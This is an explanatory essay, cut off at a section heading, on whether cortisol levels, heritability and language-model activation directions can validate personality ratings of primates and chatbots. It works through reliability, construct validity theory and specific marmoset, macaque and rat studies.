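# Hormones, heritability, brain measures and activation directions as validation for personality ratings of animals and language models

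## What does it mean to check a personality rating against something inside the subject?

Animal personality research studies lasting differences in behaviour among members of one species. One chimpanzee may be bolder than another this year and still be bolder five years later. Animals cannot fill in questionnaires, so researchers often ask people who know them to do it instead, and the resulting score is a trait rating. Researchers have compared these ratings with hormone levels, resemblance among relatives and brain measurements to find out whether they correspond to anything in the animal. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now receive personality ratings too, and researchers with access to a model can read the numbers that make up its internal state. Whether those numbers could support a model's ratings as physiology supports an animal's depends on what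 such a check can establish.

### From keepers' scores to traits

Researchers often rate apes and monkeys with the Hominoid Personality Questionnaire, in which each item pairs an adjective with a short description of behaviour. The "sociable" item, given in *Personality traits, rank attainment, and siring success* (Weiss, Feldblum and colleagues, 2023), describes an animal that seeks out other chimpanzees, enjoys their company and deals with them amicably. The "fearful" item, given in *Personality links with lifespan in chimpanzees*, describes one that overreacts to real or imagined threats by screaming, grimacing or running away. Raters score each trait from 1 (absent or negligible) to 7 (an extremely large amount) and are told not to discuss their scores. In zoos the raters are keepers and researchers, some of whom have known the animal for decades. At Gombe National Park in Tanzania, 18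 field researchers produced 494 ratings of 141 wild chimpanzees.

Researchers then average the scores over raters and look for items whose scores are correlated. Chimpanzees with high scores on "dominant" also tend to get high scores on "decisive" and low ones on "timid" and "dependent", so a statistical procedure (factor analysis or the related principal component analysis) combines these items into one trait. Weiss and colleagues used six traits that King and Figueredo had derived in the 1990s from ratings of 100 zoo chimpanzees: Dominance, Extraversion, Conscientiousness, Agreeableness, Neuroticism and Openness. The last five share their names with the "Big Five", the standard scheme for human personality.

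These checks tell us little if two people who know the same animal give it unrelated scores. Inter-rater reliability is the share of variation in ratings that reflects differences between the animals rather than differences between raters or error, and it varies widely from item to item. For the larger of two Gombe communities, *Personality in the chimpanzees of Gombe National Park* (Weiss, 2017) reports a reliability of 0.40 for a single rater's score on "dominant", 0.21 on "sociable" and 0.04 on "predictable". Averaging scores from several raters increases reliability because errors peculiar to one rater partly cancel. If one rater's reliability is r, the average of k raters has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), so the average of three raters at 0.40 has a reliability of about 0.67. The paper reports 0.66 for the averaged "dominant" scores. The averaged "predictable" scores reach only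 0.12, and no practical number of raters would make them reliable.

### Why agreement is not enough

Averaging raters' scores cancels only the errors they do not share. Suppose every keeper in a zoo believes large males are bold. Their scores for a large, timid male will agree, and this shared mistake will raise the reliability coefficient.

Uher and Asendorpf (2008), in *Personality assessment in the Great Apes*, discuss an old form of this worry, which is that raters agree because they share an implicit theory of personality (a lay belief about which traits go together) and would agree whatever the animals were like. Human adjectives may add to the problem by inviting human interpretations. King and Figueredo themselves suggested that some words, such as "lazy", may mean different things when people apply them to chimpanzees and to humans. *On Great Ape Personality Structure* quotes that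 passage in reply to a 2026 critique of the field. *Personality trait structures across three species of Macaca* defends ratings in general but concedes that raters from different cultures may bring their own framings. The number of traits found also depends partly on the questionnaire. Uher and Asendorpf point out that one list of adjectives had yielded three factors in chimpanzees and a broader list six.

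So researchers look for evidence outside the ratings. Weiss and colleagues compared the 2010 ratings of 34 Gombe males with 37 years of records. Males with higher Dominance and lower Conscientiousness held higher rank and sired more offspring, even after controlling for their rank at the time. The result on rank is weaker evidence because the raters had followed the community for up to 35 years and almost certainly knew which males had risen in it. It would have been much harder for them to observe paternity, which the team took from genetic data.

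Katayama, Nakamichi and Yamada (June 2026) got a different result in *Comparison of personality domains derived from personality ratings and behavioral observations*, a study of 32 free-ranging Japanese macaques at Arashiyama in Kyoto. Three researchers who had known the group for at least two years rated each monkey on 55 items. Reliability ranged from 0.94 for "dominant" to zero for "anxious", and the team kept 25 items, which formed three traits: Dominance, Anxiety and Friendliness. Katayama, whose own ratings the team left out of the analysis, also watched each monkey for an average of 6.6 hours and coded 20 kinds of behaviour. Nine behavioural measures were stable enough over time to use. The team dropped two of these, time spent moving and how often other monkeys supplanted the animal (made it give up its place), because they had too little in common with the rest for a joint analysis.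 The other seven formed two components, one mostly about contact with kin and one about grooming non-kin.

The team expected the behavioural components to predict the rated traits after controlling for sex, rank, age and number of kin, but they did not. For rated Friendliness, surely the trait most likely to show a link, the estimated effect was 0.07 for contact with kin and 0.00 for grooming non-kin. Social rank was related to the ratings, with high-ranking monkeys scoring higher for both Dominance and Friendliness.

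This does not prove that the ratings are empty. With 32 animals the estimates are imprecise (the standard error on the 0.07 is 0.28), so a moderate relation could have gone undetected. Aggression, threats and supplanting others were all excluded because they were too unstable from one period to the next, which left little in the behavioural data that resembled rated Dominance or Anxiety. Grooming after a fight may also mean something different from grooming on a quiet afternoon, and the coding did not distinguish between them. Still, the raters' adequate agreement on the remaining items did not show whether monkeys rated "friendly" behave in friendly ways.

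By contrast, Uher and Asendorpf found substantial agreement between ratings and behaviour in a study of only 20 zoo apes. They set up situations meant to bring out particular traits, such as presenting a novel food or an unfamiliar object to test curiosity. The raters and the behavioural observers did not know each other's results. Items that described behaviour predicted it better than adjectives alone did. Both samples are small, and the studies differ in species, setting and method, so we cannot tell which of these differences explains the better agreement. The contrast shows that the validity of a rating needs to be tested each time.

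### Two accounts of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the attribute it is named after. Psychologists disagree about what it means to capture an attribute, and how useful a hormone level or brain scan is for validating a personality rating depends on which view is right.

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) made the term standard. An attribute like anxiety has no perfect measure to check a test against, but psychologists do have a theory, however sketchy, of how anxiety relates to other things. Cronbach and Meehl called this set of lawlike relations a nomological network. An interpretation of a test is supported when the relations that the network predicts appear in the data. They imagined a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness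 to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition. In their example, further results show that it correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. This pattern fits anxiety rather than ambition, and the near-zero correlations are as important to that conclusion as the larger ones.

On Cronbach and Meehl's account, a bodily measure such as palm sweating has no special authority. They considered identifying psychological constructs with those of genetics, neuroanatomy or biochemistry a rather minor class of validity claims. They also warned that when two measures fail to correlate as expected, the result alone cannot show whether the fault lies in one measure, the other or the theory. Still, a measure that people first accept because it correlates with another can turn out to be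 the better of the two. Their example is the thermometer, which people first trusted because it roughly agreed with how hot things felt and now trust over touch.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that this approach emphasises the wrong evidence. It considers a test valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlations with other attributes are then irrelevant, and research should study how the attribute affects the score. For a keeper's rating, the animal's disposition would affect its behaviour, the keeper would see part of that behaviour, and the keeper's beliefs about chimpanzees would shape how they turned what they saw into a number between 1 and 7.

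Larroulet Philippi (2020), in *Valid for What?*, doubts that anyone can spell out the link required by the causal account in a way that holds in every research context. *Rethinking psychological measurement validity* proposes keeping the causal requirement and adding that the effect must be strong enough. No account is generally accepted.

An internal correlate is a measurement taken inside the subject that varies with a trait rating. For Cronbach and Meehl, it adds to the network of relations that supports an interpretation of the rating, and it is useful because keepers' stereotypes do not affect a laboratory assay. If a stress hormone correlates with rated fearfulness, as theory predicts, but not with rated inventiveness, this supports interpreting the fearfulness score as a measure of fearfulness. The strength of the support depends on the size of the correlation. At a correlation of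 0.30, the two measures share 9 per cent of their variation.

For Borsboom and colleagues, the same correlation is only weak evidence that the rating is valid. Pulse and sweating rise together during exertion, but a pulse meter does not measure sweat. Similarly, if a group harasses a low-ranking monkey, the harassment may raise its stress hormones, and a keeper who keeps seeing it run away may rate it as fearful. The hormone level and the rating would then agree because both depend on rank, without a fearful disposition causing either. This possibility is realistic, since in the Arashiyama results it was rank that correlated with the ratings. On the causal account, an internal measure is strong evidence only if what it measures lies on the path from the attribute to the score. The natural way to test this is to change what it measures and see whether the behaviour, and then the rating, changes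 as well.

### Three conditions for a useful check

Whichever account one prefers, an internal measure can support a personality rating only if researchers obtain the measure independently of the rater, predict in advance how it will relate to the rating, and find that the predicted relation holds among individuals.

Independence means that neither measurement can influence the other. A keeper who has seen an animal's hormone results may adjust her scores without noticing, and a technician who knows which animals are "nervous" may treat borderline samples differently. Katayama's team took a similar precaution with behaviour by leaving out the observer's own ratings. The problem is harder to notice with language models, because one model can do several jobs. If a researcher used the same model to sort the texts that define a trait and then to rate the subject on that trait, much of the agreement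 would come from using one model for both tasks.

Predicting a correlation in advance matters because there are many internal measures to test. With six rated traits and five hormones, there are 30 correlations to compute. If none of them is real and the tests are independent, an average of 1.5 will still pass the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, and the chance that at least one will pass is almost 80 per cent. A scientist who picks out the significant correlations afterwards can nearly always think of a reason for them. The prediction also has to include the sign. If a theory could explain a hormone being high in bold animals and could equally explain it being low, neither result supports the theory.

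People most easily overlook the requirement about individuals. A trait is a lasting difference between one subject and another, whereas many internal measures, such as the stress-related hormone cortisol, change within a single subject from hour to hour. The two kinds of variation can run in opposite directions. A person's heart beats faster during exercise, but people who exercise a lot tend to have slower hearts at rest. Similarly, a hormone may rise when an animal is frightened without being higher in fearful animals. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden make the general point in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a model of how people differ from one another does not describe what goes on inside any one of them. Deliberately inducing change within subjects still has some value, and Cronbach and Meehl list it among the ways to validate a test when differences between people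 are hard to assess by other means. But it shows only that a measure responds to a state, whereas a trait rating is meant to capture a lasting difference between subjects.

### Activations, directions and ratings of a language model

A language model is a very large system of equations that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the core of such a model as a function that takes all the text so far, including the user's prompt, and returns a probability for every possible next token. Training sets the function's billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which normally stay fixed while people use the model.

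The calculation runs through a series of stages called layers. At each layer, the model has a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token in the text. Each list is often thousands of numbers long. The layer updates it, partly with information from earlier tokens, and passes it to the next layer. Unlike the parameters, activations vary with the text, so they are closer to an animal's momentary state than to its constitution.

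An activation is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The projection of an activation onto a direction in that space is how far the activation lies along that direction. To compute it, researchers scale the direction to length one, multiply the two lists entry by entry, and add up the results. In two dimensions, the activation (3, 4) has a projection of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 onto the direction (0.6, 0.8), while the activation (4, −3), which is just as long, has a projection of 0. If text that expresses agreeableness reliably projects further along some direction than text that expresses its opposite, that direction is a candidate for the trait. An arbitrary direction also gives a number for every text, so a projection can't be interpreted until someone has shown what it varies with.

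Researchers rate a model's personality either by giving it a self-report questionnaire or by having observers read its output and score it, as keepers score a chimpanzee. Ye and colleagues use "personality" to mean a systematic pattern in a model's responses, without claiming that a psychological state underlies it, and they leave open whether a trait word means the same thing for a model as for a person. They also note that a model may have seen the test items during training, so its answers could partly reproduce memorised text.

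Huang and Hadfi (2025), in *Beyond Self-Reports*, compared self-reports with observers' ratings. They used OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o to play 100 characters, each with an assigned strength from 1 to 6 on every Big Five trait. An introvert's prompt might include "timid" and "silent". Each character completed a 50-statement questionnaire about itself. Fifteen observers, also played by GPT-4o as friends, relatives and colleagues, then each had five scenes of dialogue with the character and completed the same questionnaire about it. Correlations with the assigned strengths ranged from 0.93 to 0.97 for self-reports and from 0.55 to 0.86 for observers' ratings.

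But when Huang and Hadfi had people rate a small set of the dialogues, the observers came closer than the self-reports to the human judgements on three traits: agreeableness (0.85 against 0.63), neuroticism (0.42 against 0.22) and openness (0.48 against −0.25). Self-reports were marginally closer on the other two. Huang and Hadfi conclude that the near-perfect self-reports reflected the instructions in the prompt and not how the character went on to behave.

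The observers and subjects were the same model, so whatever that model associates with the word "timid" shaped both the performance and the score, and adding observers cannot average that influence away. The 100 subjects were also one set of parameters under 100 different instructions. That is closer to one chimpanzee observed on 100 occasions than to 100 chimpanzees, so they were not separate individuals in the sense that matters for a trait.

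## Do hormone levels agree with ratings of animals?

Researchers who compare animals' personalities with their hormones have often measured cortisol, which rises under stress. The few studies that use ratings have mostly not found the expected higher cortisol in animals that people rate as fearful or anxious. Their clearest correlation is between cortisol and sociability in marmosets, and it runs in the opposite direction from the one earlier work suggested.

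### What a cortisol sample measures

Cortisol is a glucocorticoid, one of a family of hormones that help an animal cope with demands on its body. The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, activates the pituitary gland, which activates the adrenal glands. These release cortisol, which makes energy available. Tkaczynski, Ross and colleagues (2019) point out in *Repeatable glucocorticoid expression is associated with behavioural syndromes in males* that cold weather or a shortage of food can start this process, as can an attack by a rival. Pregnancy also raises cortisol. A high reading is therefore poor evidence that an animal is frightened unless researchers can rule out the other causes.

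A blood sample gives a hormone's level at one moment. *Testosterone Increases Circulating Dehydroepiandrosterone Sulfate Levels in the Male Rhesus Macaque* reports that cortisol in 18 rhesus macaques, sampled around the clock, rose gradually during the night and peaked at about the time the lights came on. If a technician took blood from the bold monkeys at dawn and from the timid ones in the afternoon, the timid ones would seem to have less cortisol even if temperament had no effect on it. Taking the sample can also change the level. Vets often anaesthetise an ape before drawing blood, and Anestis (2009), in *Urinary cortisol responses to unusual events in captive chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, treats anaesthesia as a known stressor.

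Urine collects over several hours, so it smooths out peaks in hormone levels, and researchers can get it without handling the animal. Faeces cover a longer period, with a delay that depends on digestion, so Tkaczynski's team could not link a faecal sample to any particular fight. Hair takes up cortisol as it grows, so it covers the whole period of growth, which can be weeks or months.

A measure that covers a longer period suits the study of a trait, but it also reflects lasting circumstances, such as a hostile cage-mate or a cold enclosure. Some circumstances affect a whole group. At Taï in Côte d'Ivoire, all the male chimpanzees had higher urinary cortisol when the dominance order was unstable, according to The Leakey Foundation's *Male chimpanzees reduce aggression when social relationships in their group are unstable*. If a researcher sampled half the males in a stable year and half in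 an unstable one, the two halves would differ in cortisol for reasons unrelated to personality.

### Macaques and chimpanzees

In 2004, Capitanio, Mendoza and Bentson compared personality ratings of adult male rhesus macaques with cortisol in blood taken at different times of day. Inoue-Murayama, Yokoyama and colleagues summarise the results in *Common marmoset (Callithrix jacchus) personality, subjective well-being, hair cortisol level* (2018). More excitable males had lower cortisol in the afternoon. Less confident males had lower cortisol in the morning and lacked the usual afternoon decline. Sociability was unrelated to cortisol.

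These results depend on the time of day. A team that took blood only in the morning would probably have missed the link with excitability. *Personality and Hypothalamic–Pituitary–Adrenal Axis in Older Men and Women* found a similar pattern in people when it compared cortisol in groups with high and low neuroticism scores at five points in the day. The groups did not differ significantly at any of the four points in the first 45 minutes after waking, but the more neurotic group had higher cortisol at bedtime (p = 0.044). The difference may be real, since cortisol should be low by bedtime and may not fall as far in people who worry. But testing at five times of day makes a false positive more likely, and 0.044 is only just significant.

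Anestis (2005), in *Behavioral style, dominance rank, and urinary cortisol in young chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, studied captive animals at a research centre in Louisiana. She observed the chimpanzees' behaviour instead of using trait ratings, and combined her observations into six components that she labelled smart, aggressive, playful, mellow, affiliative and friendly. Chimpanzees with high "smart" scores had significantly higher baseline cortisol than those with low scores, while dominance rank predicted cortisol poorly. The result for smart animals does not follow from the usual idea that cortisol goes with a nervous temperament. With six components to test, a single significant result could also be due to chance.

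The broadest test of a rating scale comes from a Texas doctoral dissertation, *Scale development and construct validation of a chimpanzee rating scale*. Twenty-one people who had worked with the animals for six months to 20 years rated 143 chimpanzees on a new 41-item scale. Only one item, "predictable", was unreliable, and raters at Gombe had also failed to agree on it. The other 40 formed six factors: Reactivity, Dominance, Openness, Extroversion, Agreeableness and Conscientiousness. The dissertation then tested predictions about how each factor would relate to cortisol, blood chemistry, injuries, illnesses, sex, age, rearing history, everyday behaviour and reactions to a novel stimulus.

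It found a lack of convergent evidence, meaning that the factors did not correlate with the things they were supposed to be related to. It did find some discriminant evidence, meaning that the factors were unrelated to things they were supposed to be unrelated to. Discriminant evidence is worth very little without convergent evidence, because even random answers to the questionnaires would be unrelated to nearly everything and would pass most discriminant tests. Cortisol alone can't explain the result, because the predictions covered much more than cortisol. The raters agreed well enough on 40 of 41 items, but their ratings still did not show the expected relations with anything outside the ratings.

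### Sociable marmosets had more cortisol

The marmoset study gives the most detailed figures for ratings and cortisol. It covered 77 common marmosets, which are small New World monkeys, at a research centre in Kobe. Three keepers who had known the animals for one to ten years completed the 54-item Hominoid Personality Questionnaire, and two or three of them rated each marmoset. The team dropped seven items, including "anxious", because their reliabilities were below zero. The rest formed three traits: Dominance (defiant, aggressive and excitable), Sociability (helpful, playful and seldom solitary) and Neuroticism (timid, fearful and unstable). The averaged ratings had reliabilities of 0.64 for Dominance, 0.70 for Sociability and 0.50 for Neuroticism.

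Inoue-Murayama and colleagues measured cortisol in hair cut from marmosets' tails and had complete data for 53 animals. Cortisol correlated at −0.30 with Dominance, 0.43 with Sociability and −0.27 with Neuroticism. It also correlated at 0.33 with subjective well-being, the keepers' separate rating of how happy and satisfied each animal was. Because they tested four correlations, the researchers divided the usual 5 per cent significance threshold by four, and only the correlation with Sociability (p = 0.001) passed.

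Rated Sociability and hair cortisol had a correlation of 0.43, so they shared about 18 per cent of their variation (0.43 squared is 0.18). The 95 per cent interval for the correlation runs from 0.19 to 0.63, which corresponds to between 4 and 40 per cent of shared variation.

Errors in the ratings probably reduced the correlation. If two measures have reliabilities a and b, and their errors are random, the expected correlation between them is the correlation between the underlying attributes multiplied by √(a × b). To correct for the ratings alone, we divide 0.43 by √0.70, or about 0.84, and get 0.51, which raises the shared variation to 26 per cent. We can't make the same correction for the hormone measurements because nobody knows how well one hair measurement represents a marmoset's usual level. The team reports that repeated laboratory tests varied by about 4 to 8 per cent, but that only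 describes the precision of the test, and doesn't show whether hair from the same animal would give a similar value a year later.

The well-being ratings had a reliability of only 0.32, so the same correction would raise their correlation with cortisol from 0.33 to 0.58. But it would also widen the interval from 0.07–0.55 to 0.12–0.97, which is compatible with almost any positive relation. The correction doesn't remove any mistakes the keepers shared, either.

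The small sample is another reason to think the 0.43 may be an overestimate. With 53 animals, a correlation had to reach about 0.34 to pass the team's adjusted threshold for significance. A true correlation of 0.20 would therefore have passed only if the study overestimated it. A replication might find a real but much smaller relation.

### What a correlation with the wrong sign can establish

Marmosets rated as more sociable had more cortisol in their hair, and those rated as more neurotic tended to have less, though not significantly (p = 0.054). Inoue-Murayama and colleagues acknowledge that these results are inconsistent with previous findings. Earlier studies of rhesus macaques had linked high hair cortisol to stronger reactions to a human intruder, less social engagement and less play, which suggests the opposite pattern. The marmosets that keepers judged happiest also tended to have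 the most hair cortisol, even though the researchers describe it as a marker of chronic stress.

Studies of other animals do not help explain the sign. *Coping styles vary with species' sociality and life history* (2023), a meta-analysis across species, found that most personality traits had no consistent relation to glucocorticoid levels, either at baseline or after stress. The exceptions were aggression and sociability, which both correlated negatively with baseline levels. *Potential applications of personality assessments to the management of non-human primates* (Norman, Rowden and Cowlishaw, 2021), a review of primate research, reports that wild chacma baboons with high "loner" scores had higher glucocorticoid levels.

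I think the marmoset correlation would provide a little validation if it were clear exactly what it validates.

If the Sociability scores were pure noise, a correlation at least this far from zero, in either direction, would occur in only about one in a thousand samples. So the scores probably carry some information about the marmosets or their circumstances. But the correlation does not show that they measure sociability, since the theory predicted the opposite relation. As Cronbach and Meehl warned, we cannot tell from such a result alone whether the ratings, the hormone measure or the theory is at fault.

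Inoue-Murayama and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the theory. Marmosets breed cooperatively, with group members helping to raise the young, and low-ranking marmosets have less cortisol than high-ranking ones, whereas high- and low-ranking rhesus macaques have similar levels. If stress works differently in marmoset society, the relation between cortisol and personality may differ too. This is plausible, but the team could not test it because they had detailed information on rank for only four animals. Other explanations are equally easy to invent. Playful, curious animals may have more cortisol because they need more energy, which cortisol makes available. If the correlation had been negative, one could have said that sociable animals get more support from their companions and so feel less stress.

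Researchers have similar freedom in deciding which traits correspond across species. The marmosets' Dominance trait includes "aggressive" and "excitable", and its correlation of −0.30 fits both the low afternoon cortisol of excitable rhesus macaques and the negative relation with aggression across species. But the team also compares this trait to one that other researchers call Confidence, and less confident macaques had low morning cortisol. The correlation is therefore a successful replication under the first comparison and a failed one under the second. Some researchers avoid the problem by making cortisol part of the definition of an anxious temperament, but then they can't use cortisol as an outside check on that temperament.

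The marmoset result would be much more convincing if someone predicted the positive correlation between sociability and hair cortisol and then found it in new animals. Inoue-Murayama and colleagues propose studying related species that also breed cooperatively, along with New World monkeys that do not. If sociable animals had high hair cortisol only in the cooperative breeders, that would support the explanation, while a different pattern would count against it.

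### Evidence from behaviour

Norman and colleagues found ratings in 67 per cent of 69 primate personality studies published between 2010 and 2020, but only 10 per cent of the studies focused on physical health, the category that included physiological measurements. Most of the wider evidence on hormones and personality therefore comes from research without ratings, in which people test animals in an unfamiliar arena or record their daily behaviour. This evidence bears on ratings indirectly, because a hormone that has little to do with how boldly animals behave can't lend much support to a rating of boldness.

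A 2018 meta-analysis pooled research across species on behaviour and internal states (metabolic rate, hormone levels, body weight and body size). Animals that were more aggressive, bold, exploratory or active tended to have higher values on these measures. But state and behaviour shared only about 5 per cent of their among-individual variation, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.22. A study of 53 animals would detect a correlation of that size only about a third of the time, even at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold.

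The meta-analysis also found that only 22 per cent of the studies claiming to estimate associations between individuals had actually done so. The difficulty is that a single measurement of each animal mixes lasting differences with passing ones. Repeatability is the share of variation in a measure that reflects lasting differences between individuals. If behaviour has a repeatability of R₁ and the hormone has a repeatability of R₂, the correlation across single measurements is

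r = r_among × √(R₁R₂) + r_within × √((1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)).

Here r_among is the correlation between the animals' lasting levels, and r_within is the correlation between their fluctuations around those levels. If R₁ is 0.40 and R₂ is 0.08, r_among gets a weight of 0.18 and r_within a weight of 0.74. If being trapped makes animals restless and raises their cortisol, a study that measures each animal once may therefore find a strong correlation even if restless individuals do not usually have more cortisol than calm ones.

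Ratings have an advantage here because they draw on a keeper's months or years of acquaintance with the animal, so they depend much less on its mood on the day of the hormone sample. Combining ratings with hair cortisol makes sense for the same reason, although lasting circumstances can still affect both.

Tkaczynski and colleagues avoided the problem by collecting about 33 faecal samples from each of 12 male and 13 female wild Barbary macaques in Morocco. They scored Excitability, Sociability and Tactility from observed behaviour. They predicted that excitable animals would have lower glucocorticoid levels, because active, aggressive animals are thought to have a less active stress system. Excitable males did have lower levels (p = 0.047), but there was no such relation in females (p = 0.60). Sociability and Tactility were unrelated to glucocorticoid levels in both sexes.

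The result for males had the predicted sign, unlike the marmoset correlation. But it comes from only 12 animals, and its 95 per cent interval, −0.474 to 0.006, just includes zero. When the team tested the eight behaviours that make up Excitability separately, only embracing was significantly related to the hormone. Males that embraced more often had higher levels, whereas males with higher overall Excitability tended to have lower levels.

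### When something else explains the correlation

Even a sound correlation between individuals may exist only because both measures depend on a third factor. Qiu, Schradin and colleagues (2025), in *Associations between metabolic rate and personality in a free-living small mammal*, studied this possibility in 75 wild female bush Karoo rats in South Africa. They measured how readily each rat entered an unfamiliar arena, how far it travelled there and how long it spent exploring. They then measured its resting metabolic rate, the energy it used while inactive, from its oxygen consumption. Researchers have proposed metabolic rate, like hormones, as a source of personality differences.

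Rats with higher metabolic rates travelled further and explored more, with standardised effects of 0.17 and 0.23. But when the team used path analysis, which estimates several relations at once, to account for date of birth and other conditions, they found no significant direct link between behaviour and metabolism. Rats born later in the season explored more (0.37) and had higher metabolic rates (0.24). Qiu and colleagues think competition may be the reason. Late in the season, the population is denser and fewer of the stick shelters the rats live in are free, so bold, active animals may do better.

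Date of birth may not be the whole explanation. If it were the only source of the correlation between exploration and metabolic rate, the correlation would be about 0.09, the product of its effects on the two traits (0.37 × 0.24). The simple analysis found 0.23. The path model also allowed for year, age, temperature and food supply, and some of these may account for the rest. A weak direct link is also possible, since 75 animals are too few to rule one out. Still, a researcher who ran only the simple analysis would have reported a physiological basis for personality that mostly disappeared in the path model.

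In primates, rank is the obvious candidate for a third variable, and researchers can change it experimentally. One experiment changed the dominance ranks of 45 female rhesus macaques twice, so researchers could study each female at two ranks. Boldness and "social approachability" depended strongly on rank. In low-ranking females, approachability and anxiousness were also related to cortisol regulation. A keeper who knew one of these monkeys at only one rank might easily mistake the effects of her rank for her personality.

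The relationship between rank and cortisol can differ between groups of the same species. Higher-ranking male chimpanzees had more urinary cortisol at Kibale in Uganda, but rank and cortisol were unrelated at Taï. Researchers therefore need to measure rank in the group they are studying. The marmoset team could not measure rank, so nobody knows whether it explains the correlation they found.

### The trouble with a single sample

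The hormone measurements could be at fault rather than the ratings, and the Barbary macaque data give this explanation a good deal of support. After the team allowed for rank, temperature, season and group, the repeatability of glucocorticoid levels was 0.078 in males and 0.063 in females, so over 90 per cent of the remaining variation between samples did not come from lasting differences between the animals. Repeatability in males was higher, at 0.21, during one mating season, but close to zero in the season that followed.

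Suppose the true correlation between a trait and an animal's usual cortisol level is 0.50, and the ratings have a reliability of 0.70. With one faecal sample per animal and a repeatability of 0.078, the expected correlation is only 0.12, and a study would need about 570 animals to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Averaging 33 samples per animal raises the reliability of the hormone measure to about 0.74, by the same formula used for averaging raters. The expected correlation then rises to 0.36, and about 60 animals would be enough. These figures assume that errors in different samples are independent, which is optimistic for samples from the same season.

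Taking every sample at the same hour does not fully solve the problem. Sonnweber, Araya-Ajoy and colleagues (2018) found in *Circadian Rhythms of Urinary Cortisol Levels Vary Between Individuals* that the daily rhythm of urinary cortisol differs among wild male chimpanzees. One male may have more cortisol than another in the morning and less in the evening, in which case neither sample alone shows who has more over the day.

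*Stress-induced plasma cortisol concentrations in infancy are associated with later parenting behaviors* (Wood, Halter and colleagues, 2021) describes cortisol levels after a stressor as stable over development. If so, a single blood sample taken after a standard stressor could be more informative than one taken at rest. But not all responses to stress are stable. When Qiu and colleagues exposed their rats to a loud alarm, the rise in metabolic rate had almost no long-term repeatability, while resting metabolic rate had a repeatability of 0.39.

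Poor sampling could therefore explain why a study of blood or urine finds nothing. It explains the weak results in Barbary macaques less well, because each animal had about 33 samples. It also doesn't explain the 5 per cent figure very well, because that figure measures variation among individuals, and a proper estimate separates this from fluctuations within each animal. Nor does it explain the marmoset result. Random measurement error pulls a correlation towards zero, so it could have hidden a negative relation between sociability and cortisol, but it is very unlikely to have turned it into a positive correlation of 0.43.

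## What does it show when a rated trait is heritable?

Relatedness is an appealing check on personality ratings because it can be established without judging an animal's character and, unlike cortisol, which changes by the hour, it stays the same for life. In most studies, close relatives get more similar ratings than unrelated animals. This similarity is hard to interpret because relatives also tend to look alike, live together and have the same keepers, and because nearly every difference researchers have studied in people runs in families.

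### How a pedigree separates genes from homes

Heritability is the share of variation in a trait, within one population, that is statistically attributable to genetic differences. Pedigree studies usually estimate it as

h² = V_A / V_P,

where V_P is the total variance of the ratings and V_A is the additive genetic variance, the part that comes from gene variants whose effects simply add up. Relatives share these effects in proportion to their relatedness, which is one half for full siblings or a parent and its offspring, one quarter for half-siblings and zero for unrelated animals.

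Heritability describes differences between animals, not how any one animal develops. Turkheimer (2016) points out in *Weak Genetic Explanation 20 Years Later* that having two arms has a heritability of zero. Genes matter for growing arms, but almost everyone has two, so there is hardly any variation for genetic differences to explain. Heritability also depends on how much the animals' surroundings differ. If a zoo gave all its animals identical lives, less of the variation between them would come from experience, and heritability would rise without any change in their genes.

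To estimate V_A, researchers use what they call an animal model, which splits each rating into parts:

rating = average + genetic value + home effect + residual.

To estimate heritability, researchers start with the relatedness, R, of every pair of animals. They assume that two animals' genetic values are similar in proportion to R, and that animals in the same home share its effect. The expected covariance between two animals' ratings is therefore R × V_A, plus V_C if they live together, where V_A is the additive genetic variance and V_C is the variance among homes. The residual variance, V_E, includes the raters' random errors and any other variation that follows neither kinship nor home.

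Suppose the ratings have a total variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.10 between unrelated animals in the same zoo and 0.20 between full siblings in different zoos. The unrelated animals share only a home, so V_C is 0.10. The siblings share only half their additive genetic effects, so V_A is 0.20 / 0.5 = 0.40. The remaining 0.50 is V_E. Full siblings in the same zoo should have a correlation of 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30. Real pedigrees include many kinds of relatives and homes, and the software estimates the variances that best fit all the pairs together.

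Researchers can separate genetic effects from the effects of a shared home only if kinship and home do not coincide. If each family lived in its own zoo, nobody could tell how much of the resemblance within families was genetic. And if researchers leave the home effect out of the model, much of the resemblance caused by a shared home will count as genetic.

### How a rater's projection could follow the family tree

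A heritability clearly above zero shows that keepers' scores for a trait such as "bold" are not just noise or the keepers' imagination. If they were, two half-sisters in different zoos should have scores no more alike than those of two unrelated animals.

But a keeper's mistakes may not be random. The keepers who believe that large males are bold will tend to give them higher "bold" scores, and body size is heritable in most animals. If size has a heritability of 0.60 and keepers' reactions to it produce half the variation in the scores, size alone would give the scores a heritability of about 0.30, even if it is unrelated to how the animals behave. The same could happen with a fierce-looking face or a nervous-sounding voice. Borsboom and colleagues' causal account of validity requires differences in the trait itself to cause differences in the scores. In these cases, genes would affect the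 scores without acting through the trait.

Keepers also often know which animals are related. Someone who remembers a difficult mother may expect her daughter to be difficult and score her accordingly. Researchers could test for this by comparing half-siblings who share a mother with half-siblings who share a father. Both kinds of pairs are equally related, but keepers can see which infant clings to which female, while identifying the father in a mixed group often takes a genetic test. If only maternal half-siblings had similar ratings, either the keepers' expectations or the mother's care would be a better explanation than genes.

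Relatives who live together usually have the same raters. If keepers at one zoo give generous scores, all the animals there will seem alike, and if many of them are related, the similarity can be mistaken for heritability.

### Two estimates for zoo chimpanzees

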